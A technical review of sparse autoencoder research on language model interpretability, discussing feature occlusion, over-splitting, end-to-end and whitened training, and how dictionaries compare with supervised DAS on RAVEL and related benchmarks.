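The web-text dictionaries were weak even by their own training objective. Between 20% and 90% of their latents were almost never active, depending on the point in the circuit. Their reconstructions recovered 40% to 90% of the language model's performance on web text, relative to replacing activations with their average. In the first version's control test, they did about as badly as task-trained dictionaries with random directions. Better training might have improved their results considerably.

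In a smaller experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries for a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, using the text the model was trained on. They gave the model prompts about a child who loves an animal and a sport, and tried to change one without changing the other. When they replaced the activation with one from a prompt about a different animal, the new animal became the model's top choice among six animals 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the supervised edit. Changing up to eight of the dictionary's latents had less effect than the supervised edit, even though the dictionary explained the variance well.

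### What the task-trained dictionaries rule out

Every task prompt contains a repeated name and an answer name in a particular order. The standard dictionaries trained on these prompts still performed worse than the supervised one, so the rarity of such sentences in ordinary text cannot fully explain the gap. Rarity may explain part of it, since the dictionaries trained on web text performed worse still.

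TopK dictionaries also minimise squared error, yet with a suitable limit on active latents they came close to the supervised dictionary. This weakens a simple case against squared error, because the reconstruction loss did not prevent a dictionary from learning useful latents, at least for the answer name and the order.

The conditions were unusually favourable, though. Makelov and colleagues knew that three variables described each prompt, so they set the limit to three active latents. Nobody knows the right number for ordinary text. Their comparison of edits with the newer designs also left out the repeated name, the variable that standard dictionaries had most trouble with.

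### Feature occlusion

The trouble with the repeated name was clearest in the queries of one name mover head. These 64-number vectors contain both names, and removing either one changes the log-probability gap by about 0.5. A dictionary that learned features according to their causal importance should therefore treat the two names about equally.

Makelov and colleagues trained standard sparse autoencoders on these queries, with 1,024 to 8,192 latents and sparsity penalties that differed by a factor of 100. They counted a name as found if some latent identified it in that role with an F1 score of at least 0.5. Here are the results for the penalty that worked best:

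| Latents in the dictionary | Answer names found | Repeated names found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 81% | 5% |
| 2,048 | 82% | 5% |
| 4,096 | 84% | 9% |
| 8,192 | 85% | 10% |

No setting found more than 22 of the 216 repeated names. Weakening the penalty reduced the number of answer names found without increasing the number of repeated names found, and no names of either kind were found at the strongest penalty.

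Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. They suspected magnitude was the cause, because the supervised vectors for answer names were "significantly (but not by much)" longer than those for repeated names. To test this, they subtracted a growing fraction of the answer name's vector from every activation and trained new dictionaries. With 1,024 latents and a moderate penalty, the dictionaries at first found 38% of answer names and 1% of repeated names. As the answer vectors shrank, the dictionaries found fewer answer names and steadily more repeated ones.

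This is the most direct evidence that differences in magnitude cause occlusion. The training data were the same apart from the subtraction, and each name was about as common in one role as in the other, so frequency cannot explain the difference. But shrinking one set of vectors also reduces how much it interferes with the other. Lengthening the repeated names' vectors instead would help separate the two explanations.

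The simple estimate of the loss from omitting a feature, p·m², does not predict such a lopsided result. The two sets of names have equal frequencies and nearly equal magnitudes, so omitting either would add almost the same loss. The dictionaries also had enough latents, since one for each name in each role plus two for the order would take only 434.

A toy model reproduced part of the effect. Makelov and colleagues summed pairs of random vectors, one from a longer set and one from a shorter set, with the same average lengths as the real name vectors. Sparse autoencoders easily learned a latent for each longer vector but had more difficulty with the shorter ones when a match required an F1 score of 0.9. At lower thresholds, the difference shrank and eventually disappeared, whereas in GPT-2 small it was very large at 0.5. A small difference in length can therefore cause some occlusion, but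 something else about the real activations probably made it much worse.

The measure may also exaggerate how much the dictionary missed. Suppose one latent is active for exactly four equally common repeated names. Its recall for each name is perfect, but its precision is only 25%, so its F1 score is 0.4 and none of the four counts as found. Several such latents together could still identify the name. Makelov and colleagues think their dictionaries often worked roughly like this, with latents for small, overlapping groups of names. Occlusion would then mean that the dictionary lacked a latent specific to each repeated name, not that it lost the information.

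Even so, the lack of clean latents seems to have mattered for editing. In the first version's control test, edits to the repeated name in the name movers' queries failed with standard task-trained dictionaries, while the supervised edits worked. Occlusion therefore supports the third step in the argument, that dictionaries lack clean latents for some variables. It gives weaker support to the idea that those variables have low variance, because the repeated names' vectors were only slightly shorter.

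### One binary variable, many latents

The order of the names has only two values, so two latents would be enough to represent it. In the same head's queries, the dictionaries often used ten or more. Each was active on a small set of prompts with the same order, and the sets hardly overlapped. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting, and they could find no clear meaning in the individual latents, even after considering combinations such as a particular name in a particular position.

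Dictionaries trained from different random starting points, or on different samples of prompts, split the order more similarly than chance would predict, so accidental features of the training data do not fully explain the split.

A second toy model suggests that the reconstruction error causes the splitting. Each artificial activation has 100 dimensions and is either +μ or −μ plus random noise. The vector μ has length 2, and the noise has variance 1 in each dimension. The binary variable is the sign of μ, which can be read correctly from the activation more than 95% of the time.

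The average squared length of these activations is 2² + 100 = 104. Two latents pointing along +μ and −μ would be enough to represent the variable. But they can only reconstruct what lies along that line, which accounts for 5 of the 104 (4 from the variable and 1 from the noise). The remaining 99 is noise in other directions, and a dictionary with more latents can reduce the error by fitting some of it.

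Makelov and colleagues compared the best two-latent dictionary with one that had 1,000 latents pointing in random directions drawn from the same kind of data. The larger dictionary had a lower total loss for every sparsity penalty they tried, including penalties close to zero, where the loss was almost entirely squared error. A stronger penalty did not reverse the result before the two-latent dictionary had almost stopped responding to the data. The many-latent dictionaries they trained on these activations also split the variable.

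The toy model illustrates the case against squared error better than occlusion does. The variable makes up only 4% of the average squared length, and fitting meaningless noise lowers the loss more than keeping the variable in two clean latents. It is less clear how well this describes GPT-2 small, where the supervised dictionary approximates the activations well with just three vectors, leaving less noise to fit.

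Over-splitting also harms some edits less than others. A search that chooses latents separately for each prompt can pick whichever fragment is active, and a learned mask can include all the fragments. Over-splitting is a bigger problem for someone looking for a single latent that means "the answer came first".

### Subject–verb agreement with fewer than 100 latents

Sparse autoencoders look much better in studies that try to explain a whole behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, chooses verbs that agree with their subjects, such as "are" after "The parents". They trained dictionaries on the outputs of the model's attention and MLP layers and on its residual stream. (MLP layers process each token separately.)

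They estimated how much each latent affected the choice of verb, kept those with the largest effects, and set everything else to its average value. If m is the model's preference for the correct verb form, the faithfulness of a circuit C is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))

Fewer than 100 units, each a latent or an error term at a particular token, accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. Turning off a few of the circuit's units eliminated the model's ability to do the task, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be turned off for the same effect. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier components often respond to specific words that differ between the training and test sentences.

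Marks and colleagues let circuits include reconstruction errors, which contained between 1% and 15% of the variance, and the circuits relied heavily on them. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful even a large circuit could be. Removing the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

The missing variance may not have encoded grammatical number, because the residual stream carries everything that later layers use, and discarding part of it could damage the model in many ways. Turning off a few latents eliminated agreement even with every error term left in place, so the error terms alone were not enough for the task. Much of the information about number must therefore have passed through latents, contrary to the idea that dictionaries generally miss what tasks depend on.

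The comparison with neurons has not held up as well. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that the comparison used the numbers in each MLP layer's output. They used the layer's internal activations instead, before the final matrix mixes them together. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller on the same agreement task in Llama-3.1-8B. When they also used a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. The resulting circuits were about as compact as those made of latents and had no reconstruction errors.

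Arora and colleagues also found neurons for a geographical attribute. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressing two neurons associated with Texas made it name another state's capital. This is only one example, with a steering strength chosen to fit it, but it suggests that compact circuits are not unique to learned dictionaries.

Marks and colleagues also used latents to separate two variables. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it mostly learned gender. They inspected the 67 latents in its circuit and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 62% to 88.5%, while accuracy for gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance. Removing 55 neurons chosen using balanced labels worked less well, giving accuracies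 of 75.5% for profession and 73% for gender.

This experiment succeeded in isolating a variable, but deleting gender is easier than swapping it. Deletion can remove many impure latents as long as enough information about profession survives, while a swap also has to put a usable new value in their place. SAEBench's spurious correlation removal score, which automates a similar test, failed Chanin's reliability checks, though those checks do not apply directly to the original experiment.

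### Latents that mark plurals without affecting the verb

The same behaviour shows why it is hard to equate a variable with a set of latents. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, looked for latents that distinguish plural nouns from singular ones in Pythia-70M. They then replaced each latent's value with its value in a matching sentence of the opposite grammatical number, and measured how the model's preference changed across 367 pairs of verb forms. More latents marked plural nouns than affected the model's choice of verb form.

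In the model's embedding layer, which converts each token to a vector, seven or eight latents (depending on the type of sentence) affected the verb. They responded to different kinds of plural noun. One responded most to words for people, such as "women" and "children", another to words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third to words from art and religion. The dictionary had split grammatical number across several latents according to the nouns' meaning.

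For sentences such as "The dogs that the woman sees", changing one of these latents from its plural to its singular value closed between 20% and 64% of the gap in verb preference. The eight effects add up to 360%, so they must overlap considerably. Solinsky and Pakhomov define a latent's value as the activation's dot product with its direction, so changing one latent also changes the values of others whose directions partly align with it.

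The larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, each had one dominant plural latent across all three sentence types tested. In Llama, changing this latent from singular to plural closed 67–96% of the gap. Almost all the number latents in the three models' embeddings marked plurals, which suggests the models treat singular as the default. A single latent can therefore represent a binary variable by being high for one value and low for the other, so over-splitting is not inevitable.

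An edit can also work through a latent that the model does not normally use for the task. When Solinsky and Pakhomov raised one MLP latent in Pythia-70M at the end of a sentence, it strongly promoted plural verbs. But in sentences such as "The man that the dogs see", the latent's normal value followed "dogs", not the subject "man", so the model was not using it to make the main verb agree. A successful edit alone does not show that a latent carries the variable, and the same concern applies to subspaces that DAS finds.

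The dictionaries' explained variance did not reveal these problems. It was mostly between 80% and 90%, and about the same for dictionaries trained on an untrained copy of Pythia-70M, which had not learned any grammar.

### Why a compact circuit can still mix variables

Agreement studies use pairs of sentences that differ only in grammatical number. A latent for "plural people" is useful in such a circuit because it carries number, and the test does not penalize its association with people. If a researcher copied this latent into a sentence about a lamp, the edit might change the verb correctly but also make the model treat the lamp more like a person. The agreement test would not detect this second effect because it measures only the verb.

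A latent for Paris would make a very compact circuit for the answer "Europe", even though swapping it would also change the country and language.

Makelov and colleagues describe an extreme version for the name task, in which a dictionary has a separate latent for every combination of repeated name, answer name and order. It would need nearly 93,000 latents, but only one would have to be active on each prompt. That latent could reconstruct almost everything relevant to the task, and a circuit made from such latents would be tiny. But copying the latent from another prompt would transfer all three variables together.

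Their control test could miss this failure if it checked only the model's answer. The target prompt differs from the original only in the variable they want to change, so replacing everything still gives the right answer. They therefore also measured how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed. MIB's city test is stricter in this respect, because Paris and Tokyo differ in many attributes. This difference could partly explain why TopK dictionaries came close to supervised ones on the name task, while sparse autoencoders trail DAS on MIB.

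## Does the gap close when the training objective changes?

If squared error is the main reason that sparse autoencoders score lower than DAS, dictionaries trained on a better objective should separate variables much more cleanly. In SAEBench, dictionaries score about 0.70 on RAVEL and the supervised reference scores 0.87, so a gain of 0.01 would leave almost the whole gap unexplained. For a fair comparison, everything except the objective should be the same, including the architecture, number of latents, L0 and training text.

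### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger tested whether learned masks could separate a city's country from its continent in four public dictionaries for GPT-2 small. Because GPT-2 small is a weak model, they began every prompt with five solved examples, such as "Toronto is a city in the country of Canada". They used only the 40 cities whose names are a single token and whose country and continent the model predicted correctly.

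OpenAI's dictionary is a TopK sparse autoencoder, and Joseph Bloom's is a standard one with a sparsity penalty. Both are trained to minimise squared error. The other two, from Braun and colleagues, are end-to-end sparse autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output. The table shows layer 1 results for edits that should change the country but keep the continent. The last column gives scores for the opposite edit.

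| Features | Country changed | Continent kept | Score | Correct answers from the reconstruction | Score, continent edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 93–94 | 93–94 | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 100 | 72 |
| OpenAI (TopK) | 95 | 51 | 73 | 95 | 73 |
| Bloom (standard) | 49 | 36 | 43 | 56 | 45 |
| End-to-end | 84 | 24 | 54 | 67 | 52 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 | 1 | 57 |

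The fifth column shows how often the model still answered correctly when it ran on the dictionary's reconstruction and nobody had swapped any latents.

### Do scores of 71 to 73 show any separation?

The usual baseline of 50, the score for an edit that changes nothing, assumes that the two cities always differ in both attributes. Against that baseline, 71 to 73 looks like a moderate success, but Chaudhary and Geiger generated 1,600 edits per attribute from their 40 cities, which is every ordered pair (40 × 40), so many pairs must share a continent. Replacing the whole activation on "Paris" with the one on "Madrid" is a perfect country edit, because it changes the country to Spain and leaves the continent as Europe.

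Let q be the share of pairs on the same continent. On country edits, swapping the whole activation every time would score

½(100 + 100q)

because the country always changes and the continent survives in a share q of cases. Doing nothing would get the same score on continent edits, where the country always survives and the continent is already right in a share q of cases.

If the cities were spread evenly over six continents, q would be about 0.17 and these trivial edits would score 58. If 60% were in North America, 25% in Europe and 15% in Asia, q would be about 0.45 and they would score 72. Cities with single-token names that GPT-2 small knows well are more likely to resemble the second case.

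The results for neurons look much like those for the trivial edits. The country mask swapped 89% of the neurons and the continent mask swapped 12%. The continent answer was right 46% of the time after country edits and 48% of the time after continent edits, which is what we would expect if q were a little under 0.5 and neither mask had separated anything. For OpenAI's dictionary, the continent answer was right 51% of the time after country edits and 49% after continent edits, and the masks swapped about 70% and 30% of the active latents. Chaudhary and Geiger plot the scores of an empty intervention without giving numbers, so the exact baseline is uncertain, but the scores of 71 to 73 probably reflect little or no separation.

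DAS clearly separated the two attributes, although its score may be somewhat too high because the same cities appear in the training and test pairs. With only 40 cities in a 768-dimensional space, DAS could partly fit those particular cities.

The model still answered correctly 95% of the time from the OpenAI dictionary's reconstruction, for both countries and continents, so lost information can explain only a small part of the 21-point gap to DAS. The reconstruction preserved both facts, but the mask could not isolate latents that carried one without the other. Latents for individual cities would produce this result. But masks over neurons did about as badly, so the result does not show that training on squared error made the two facts harder to separate than they already were.

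### Training on the model's output

Braun and colleagues kept the standard architecture and sparsity penalty but changed what the dictionary has to preserve. If y is the model's distribution over next tokens when it runs on the original activation x, and ŷ is the distribution when it runs on the reconstruction x̂, their end-to-end loss is

loss = KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖f‖₁

The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, and is zero when they match. Nothing in this loss requires x̂ to resemble x. For a small error e = x − x̂, the divergence is approximately

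KL ≈ ½ eᵀGe

where the matrix G describes how strongly the output responds to changes in each direction. An error that turns "Europe" into "Asia" is now expensive, while an equally large error that leaves the output unchanged costs nothing.

The drawback is that x̂ can produce the right output by an unusual route. Braun and colleagues found that activations in later layers ended up far from their original values, and that dictionaries trained from different random starting points learned quite different latents. They therefore made a second version that also penalises squared error in the later layers. It had neither problem, but it reintroduces squared error at one remove. (Chaudhary and Geiger describe the KL term as an addition to the usual loss. In fact, neither version penalises squared error at the dictionary's own layer.)

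On ordinary text, dictionaries trained with Braun and colleagues' new objective preserve the model's predictions as well as standard ones do, with fewer active latents. At one point in the middle of GPT-2 small, a standard dictionary with 69 active latents per token raised the model's prediction loss by about 0.145. An end-to-end dictionary did equally well with 28, and the version that includes later layers did slightly better than either with 37. Giving the standard method a larger dictionary or twice as much training text made no noticeable difference. Braun and colleagues also found a direction with little effect on the output that the standard dictionary represented faithfully and the version that includes later layers did not. These results are good evidence that squared error makes dictionaries use latents for content that hardly affects the output.

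The latents they save will not necessarily go to separate attributes. The loss is still an average over ordinary text, so an attribute that rarely affects the next token adds little to it. In the invented example with 40 cities, both perfectly accurate dictionaries have a KL divergence of zero, so the sparsity penalty still favours the one with city latents.

Chaudhary and Geiger's test does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the dictionaries differ in other aspects of their training. Both end-to-end dictionaries scored well below OpenAI's, which seems to count against squared error as the cause of the gap, but OpenAI's dictionary is TopK and the end-to-end ones are not. Bloom's dictionary is a closer match because it minimises squared error and has the same architecture as the end-to-end ones. On country edits, it scored 43 at layer 1, compared with 54 and 59 for the end-to-end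 dictionaries. At layer 5 the order reversed, with 64 for Bloom's dictionary and 44 for both end-to-end ones.

The layer 5 result is harder to explain by damage to the model. The end-to-end reconstructions preserved 83–84% of the answers about countries, compared with 77% for Bloom's. But they preserved 61% and 76% of the answers about continents, compared with 86% for Bloom's, and their scores below 50 also suggest some damage.

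Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. At layer 5, the labels of the two end-to-end dictionaries are swapped between the main results and the appendix. This hardly affects the comparison because their scores are nearly identical, but it leaves unclear which dictionary damaged the continent answers more. Two of the reconstruction losses reported for layer 1 match the appendix's values for layer 5.

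The strangest result is at layer 1, where only 1% of country answers survived one reconstruction. Edits made with the same dictionary produced the right new country 86% of the time, even though they presumably used its reconstructions too. The end-to-end dictionaries that Braun and colleagues describe for this layer raise the model's prediction loss on ordinary text by only 0.015 to 0.043, from 3.14. A dictionary can preserve average performance and still lose facts about cities, but losing nearly all of them suggests a fault in the evaluation. The end-to-end scores at layer 1 are therefore weak evidence either way.

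### Changing the loss and little else

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, ran a much cleaner comparison. Karvonen, who also led the work on SAEBench, trained TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, using the same text in the same order. One set minimised squared error alone. Another minimised a combined loss throughout training:

loss = ½(‖x − x̂‖² + α·KL)

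The factor α changes with every batch so that the two terms contribute equally. A third set minimised squared error for 475 million tokens and then switched to the combined loss for the last 25 million.

The dictionaries trained on the combined loss from the start preserved the model's predictions about as well as those that switched at the end, but they scored notably lower on RAVEL and did worse on feature absorption. If squared error were preventing dictionaries from learning separate attributes, giving half the weight to the model's output should have helped at least a little.

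Karvonen suggests that training on unshuffled data could be responsible. The standard method shuffles activations from many texts, but computing the KL term requires whole passages, so the tokens in a batch are related. That can't be the whole explanation, because the dictionaries trained on squared error alone in this comparison also used unshuffled text. The lack of shuffling could still do more harm when the loss includes the KL term. In a separate check, Karvonen fine-tuned dictionaries with batches of 2 and 32 passages and found only minor differences, which makes this explanation less likely.

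The combined loss still contains squared error, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without it. Karvonen also points out that end-to-end dictionaries might be more faithful to the model's computation in ways that don't raise their SAEBench scores. This objection applies less to RAVEL, which measures whether edits change the model's own answers, than to measures based on classifiers or human labels.

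Fine-tuning existing dictionaries on the combined loss for just 15 million tokens raised RAVEL scores substantially for dictionaries with a sparsity penalty but lowered them for TopK ones. Before fine-tuning, the penalised dictionaries reconstructed activations much less accurately than the TopK ones. SAEBench leaves reconstruction errors uncorrected, so the penalised dictionaries' scores may have risen because their reconstructions did less damage, without the latents separating attributes any better. If the separation had improved, TopK scores should have risen too.

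Fine-tuning also gives some idea of how much the dictionaries missed because they were trained on squared error. It reduced the increase in the model's prediction loss by 20–50%. A rank-two change, which can alter each of the dictionary's weight matrices along only two directions, achieved more than half of that reduction. Much of the damage that fine-tuning can repair therefore seems to come from a simple error that affects many latents together, since such a small change could hardly make up for thousands of missing features.

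### Giving every direction the same variance

Whitening seems to test the variance argument more directly. It rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so every direction has a variance of one. A continent direction that had a thousandth of another direction's variance before whitening would then count equally in a squared-error loss. Delisle and Tan removed only the first principal component, which is a far milder change.

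Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained dictionaries with and without whitening for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They describe their method as giving all directions equal importance, but their loss does not do this. If zᵢ is the whitened value of component i, ẑᵢ is the dictionary's version of it and σᵢ² is the component's original variance, a loss computed on the whitened values would be

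Σᵢ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)²

Sarawatula and Klindt undo the whitening before they compute the error, which gives

Σᵢ σᵢ² (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)²

This is the ordinary squared error, and it still weights every component by its variance.

The sparsity rule does change, because it now applies to strengths in whitened units. A feature along a low-variance direction needs a larger strength in these units to make the same change to the original activation. A sparsity penalty therefore penalizes low-variance features more heavily, whereas TopK is more likely to keep them because it selects the k strongest features. The experiment changes which features the sparsity rule favors, but it doesn't remove the bias that, according to the variance argument, causes the gap.

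Sarawatula and Klindt did not measure RAVEL or any other score for editing attributes. The closest measures they used remove latents and observe the effect on classifiers:

| Measure | Penalty, standard | Penalty, whitened | TopK, standard | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
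| Spurious correlation removal | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Single latents became better detectors in both architectures, even though reconstruction got worse. The two removal measures improved only for dictionaries with a sparsity penalty, and the small changes for TopK were not statistically significant. The removal measures are also the two that failed Chanin's reliability checks.

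Even a real improvement in spurious correlation removal would be weak evidence about the loss, because other changes to training can have the same effect. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) kept squared error and the usual sparsity penalty, and only constrained each latent's encoder weights to have a dot product of one with its decoder direction. Spurious correlation removal improved at every sparsity level in Pythia-160M, and in Gemma-2-2B when more than about 110 latents were active.

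*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports RAVEL scores for dictionaries trained on whitened activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One group of these dictionaries scored 0.717 on average over five training runs. If the loss was also computed on the whitened values, this is much closer to the test needed to evaluate the variance argument. The score is about the same as the 0.70 to 0.72 that ordinary dictionaries get on this model. Those dictionaries come from other studies and differ in size and training, so the comparison could miss a gain or loss of a few hundredths, but not a gain large enough to close most of the gap to 0.87.

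### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, first added random changes to activations in GPT-2 small to measure how well the size of an error predicts the harm it does. A change's length correlated only weakly with its effect on the model's prediction loss. The effect could vary by as much as a factor of 1,000 depending on the change's direction. An estimate based on the gradient, which measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in each direction, predicted the effect much better, especially for small changes and in later layers.

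They used this to alter the way a TopK dictionary chooses its latents. If zᵢ is the strength of latent i before selection, dᵢ is its direction and g is the gradient of the prediction loss, their dictionary keeps the k latents with the highest values of

zᵢ + β zᵢ |dᵢ · g|

The second term estimates how much removing the latent would change the loss, and setting β to 100,000 gives that term a large weight. Olmo and colleagues changed which latents are trained on each token but kept the same training objective, minimising squared error.

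The resulting dictionaries preserved the model's predictions slightly better than ordinary TopK ones. Their latents were also more useful for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activation. Olmo and colleagues took the tokens that each direction most promotes and measured how much steering raised their probability. The average increase was more than five times as large as for ordinary TopK latents, with less effect on other tokens. The most effective latents in both kinds of dictionary were about equally strong, but the new dictionaries had a higher average because fewer of their latents did almost nothing.

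Olmo and colleagues report no scores for editing attributes, and their steering test is a poor substitute. A Paris latent that raised the probability of both "France" and "French" could do very well on that test but would be useless for changing the country while keeping the language. The new latents' directions were also closer to their nearest neighbours, especially where the output was sensitive, which may mean that the dictionary had split influential features into more pieces.

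Olmo and colleagues offer one possible reason for the disappointing results of end-to-end training. Steering with end-to-end latents seems to have less effect, and they cite a hypothesis that these dictionaries lower their loss by using parts of the activation space where the model's activations don't normally fall. An interchange intervention on such latents could then combine values that the later layers handle badly.

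### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the loss the same but restricted what a dictionary could learn from it. They trained four versions of a dictionary with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The first was ordinary. In the second, every latent's direction was random and fixed, so training could only adjust when and how strongly each latent was active. The third let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The fourth froze the encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent is active, at random values and let the directions change.

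If training on squared error teaches a dictionary anything useful for edits, the ordinary version should do clearly better than the restricted ones. Here are the averages over three training runs for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active latents:

| Version | Explained variance | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.720 |
| Directions near random | 0.79 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.641 |
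| Random fixed directions | 0.57 | 0.554 |

In single runs with 160 or more active latents, the fully trained dictionaries scored 0.72–0.74 and those with fixed random directions scored 0.57–0.62. Dictionaries with near-random directions reached 0.78 with 320 active latents.

One reading is that training on squared error learns little that is causally useful. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, a supervised mask might assemble a passable edit from almost any dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues also saw signs that ordinary training makes most of its progress while changing the directions very little. After 5% of training, one dictionary already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they had started.

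The results with random fixed directions count against the strongest form of this reading. These dictionaries achieved only about a quarter of the trained dictionary's improvement over the do-nothing score of 0.5 when averaged over three runs, and up to half in the single runs. Their poor reconstructions probably explain some of the shortfall. But the version with a random encoder reconstructed the activations even less accurately and still scored higher, so reconstruction quality alone doesn't explain the scores, and learning the directions seems to matter.

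The near-random version is also less random than it sounds. If r is a latent's starting direction, training can move it to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction of length one perpendicular to r. A latent can therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have one of about 0.02. When a mask swaps ten latents of equal strength that share the same u, their useful parts add up to a length of 6, while their random parts partly cancel and add up to about 2.5. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting within 0.8 of any particular feature. That is correct, but groups of latents can carry a feature without any single latent being so closely aligned with it.

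A tighter restriction had a modest effect. When the cosine similarity had to stay above 0.95, the RAVEL score fell to 0.68 and explained variance to 0.69. Even then, each direction could have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with a useful direction. These dictionaries show that good edits don't require a latent to point exactly along a continent or country direction, so a good RAVEL score doesn't prove that it does.

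### Can the test detect a better dictionary?

RAVEL may instead be too insensitive to distinguish dictionaries that differ in important ways. Korznikov and colleagues' comparison used three training runs per version, and the scores varied enough that a true difference of 0.05 between the ordinary and near-random dictionaries could easily have gone undetected.

Their results at other layers are even less informative. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. The edits had almost no effect, so the similar scores don't show what the dictionaries had learned. The model had probably already moved the relevant facts away from the city token by those layers. Chaudhary and Geiger give the same explanation for why DAS does worse after layer 7 in GPT-2 small.

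Training on more tokens doesn't necessarily raise the RAVEL score either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.657 and one trained on 500 million scored 0.641. Over the same range, accuracy at detecting a concept with one latent rose from 0.756 to 0.805. These dictionaries had about 1,300 to 1,400 active latents per token, far more than usual. That may make it easy to fit a mask that selects a usable combination of latents, even in a poorly trained dictionary.

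Reducing a known fault does not always improve the score either. *C²R* (2026) adds a loss term that encourages latents to behave consistently across samples. This reduced feature absorption and splitting in BatchTopK dictionaries, but their RAVEL scores stayed about the same. Either absorption matters less for these attributes than the example with city latents suggests, or the mask can compensate by swapping several latents together.

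RAVEL can detect large differences, since DAS reaches 0.87 and random fixed directions do much worse than learned ones. But it seems only weakly sensitive to differences between reasonably good dictionaries, so an unchanged score after a change of objective is poor evidence that the objective doesn't matter. This objection applies less to Karvonen's result, because the score fell when the loss gave more weight to the model's output.

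## What else could explain the gap?

Adding the model's output to the training loss has not narrowed the gap between sparse autoencoders and DAS. But squared error is one of several differences between the two methods, and some of the others could make sparse autoencoders perform worse than DAS under any loss.

### Supervision

DAS learns from the same kind of swap that the benchmarks score, so Mueller and colleagues find its lead unsurprising. If supervision is the main cause of the gap, every unsupervised method should score well below DAS, whatever its loss. If the main cause is squared error instead, an unsupervised method with a better loss should be able to match DAS.

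DAS also has more freedom than a mask. Choosing a k-dimensional subspace out of n dimensions means setting k(n − k) independent numbers. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and Mueller and colleagues used 288 for each city attribute, so DAS could adjust about 580,000 numbers. For the answer position, DAS used 16 dimensions and could adjust about 37,000. A mask over a dictionary of 16,384 latents has only 16,384 switches.

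If this freedom explained the gap, the gap should be wider for city attributes than for the answer position, but in MIB it is narrower. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

Learning directions from the task helps. At the best layer, DAS beats masked neurons on every city attribute and on the answer position, even though using neurons loses no information and involves no reconstruction loss. But supervision cannot explain why sparse autoencoders often do worse than neurons, because the masks for both are trained on the same answers. The supervision explanation also fits poorly with the results of Shafran and colleagues' regional method, which often comes close to DAS while using supervision only in the mask.

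### Limits on any unsupervised loss

Supervision might also matter for a more general reason. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied disentanglement, which means recovering the separate factors behind a set of data. For images, these might be an object's shape, colour and position.

Suppose the true factors z₁, z₂ and so on are independent of one another. Locatello and colleagues proved that whenever there are at least two, infinitely many transformations f mix them completely, so that each factor in f(z) depends on every factor in z, yet f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z. The same data could therefore have come from either set of factors, and no method can identify the true set from the data alone. A representation that separates one set mixes up the other.

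For example, imagine that a model stores how far north and how far east each city lies along two perpendicular directions, and that the two values vary independently and follow the same bell curve. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

a = (north + east) / √2

b = (north − east) / √2

These also vary independently and follow the same bell curve. They describe a city's location just as well, but swapping either one changes both latitude and longitude.

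The theorem applies to any loss that depends only on the activations, whether squared error or a likelihood. A loss based on the model's output uses more information, but it still cannot distinguish between two dictionaries that both reconstruct the activations perfectly.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using six methods and 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

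Disentanglement may still be possible in practice, but a method needs built-in assumptions that match the structure of the data. Sparsity is one such assumption. Matryoshka dictionaries also assume that a few general latents should be able to describe the data by themselves, which probably explains why these dictionaries absorb fewer features.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives conditions under which sparsity is enough for separately trained dictionaries to agree. Reconstruction must be accurate, the training data must be dense, and latents that are active together must be close to perpendicular. Latents must also occur in varied combinations. In particular, for every latent there must be pairs of activations that share only that latent.

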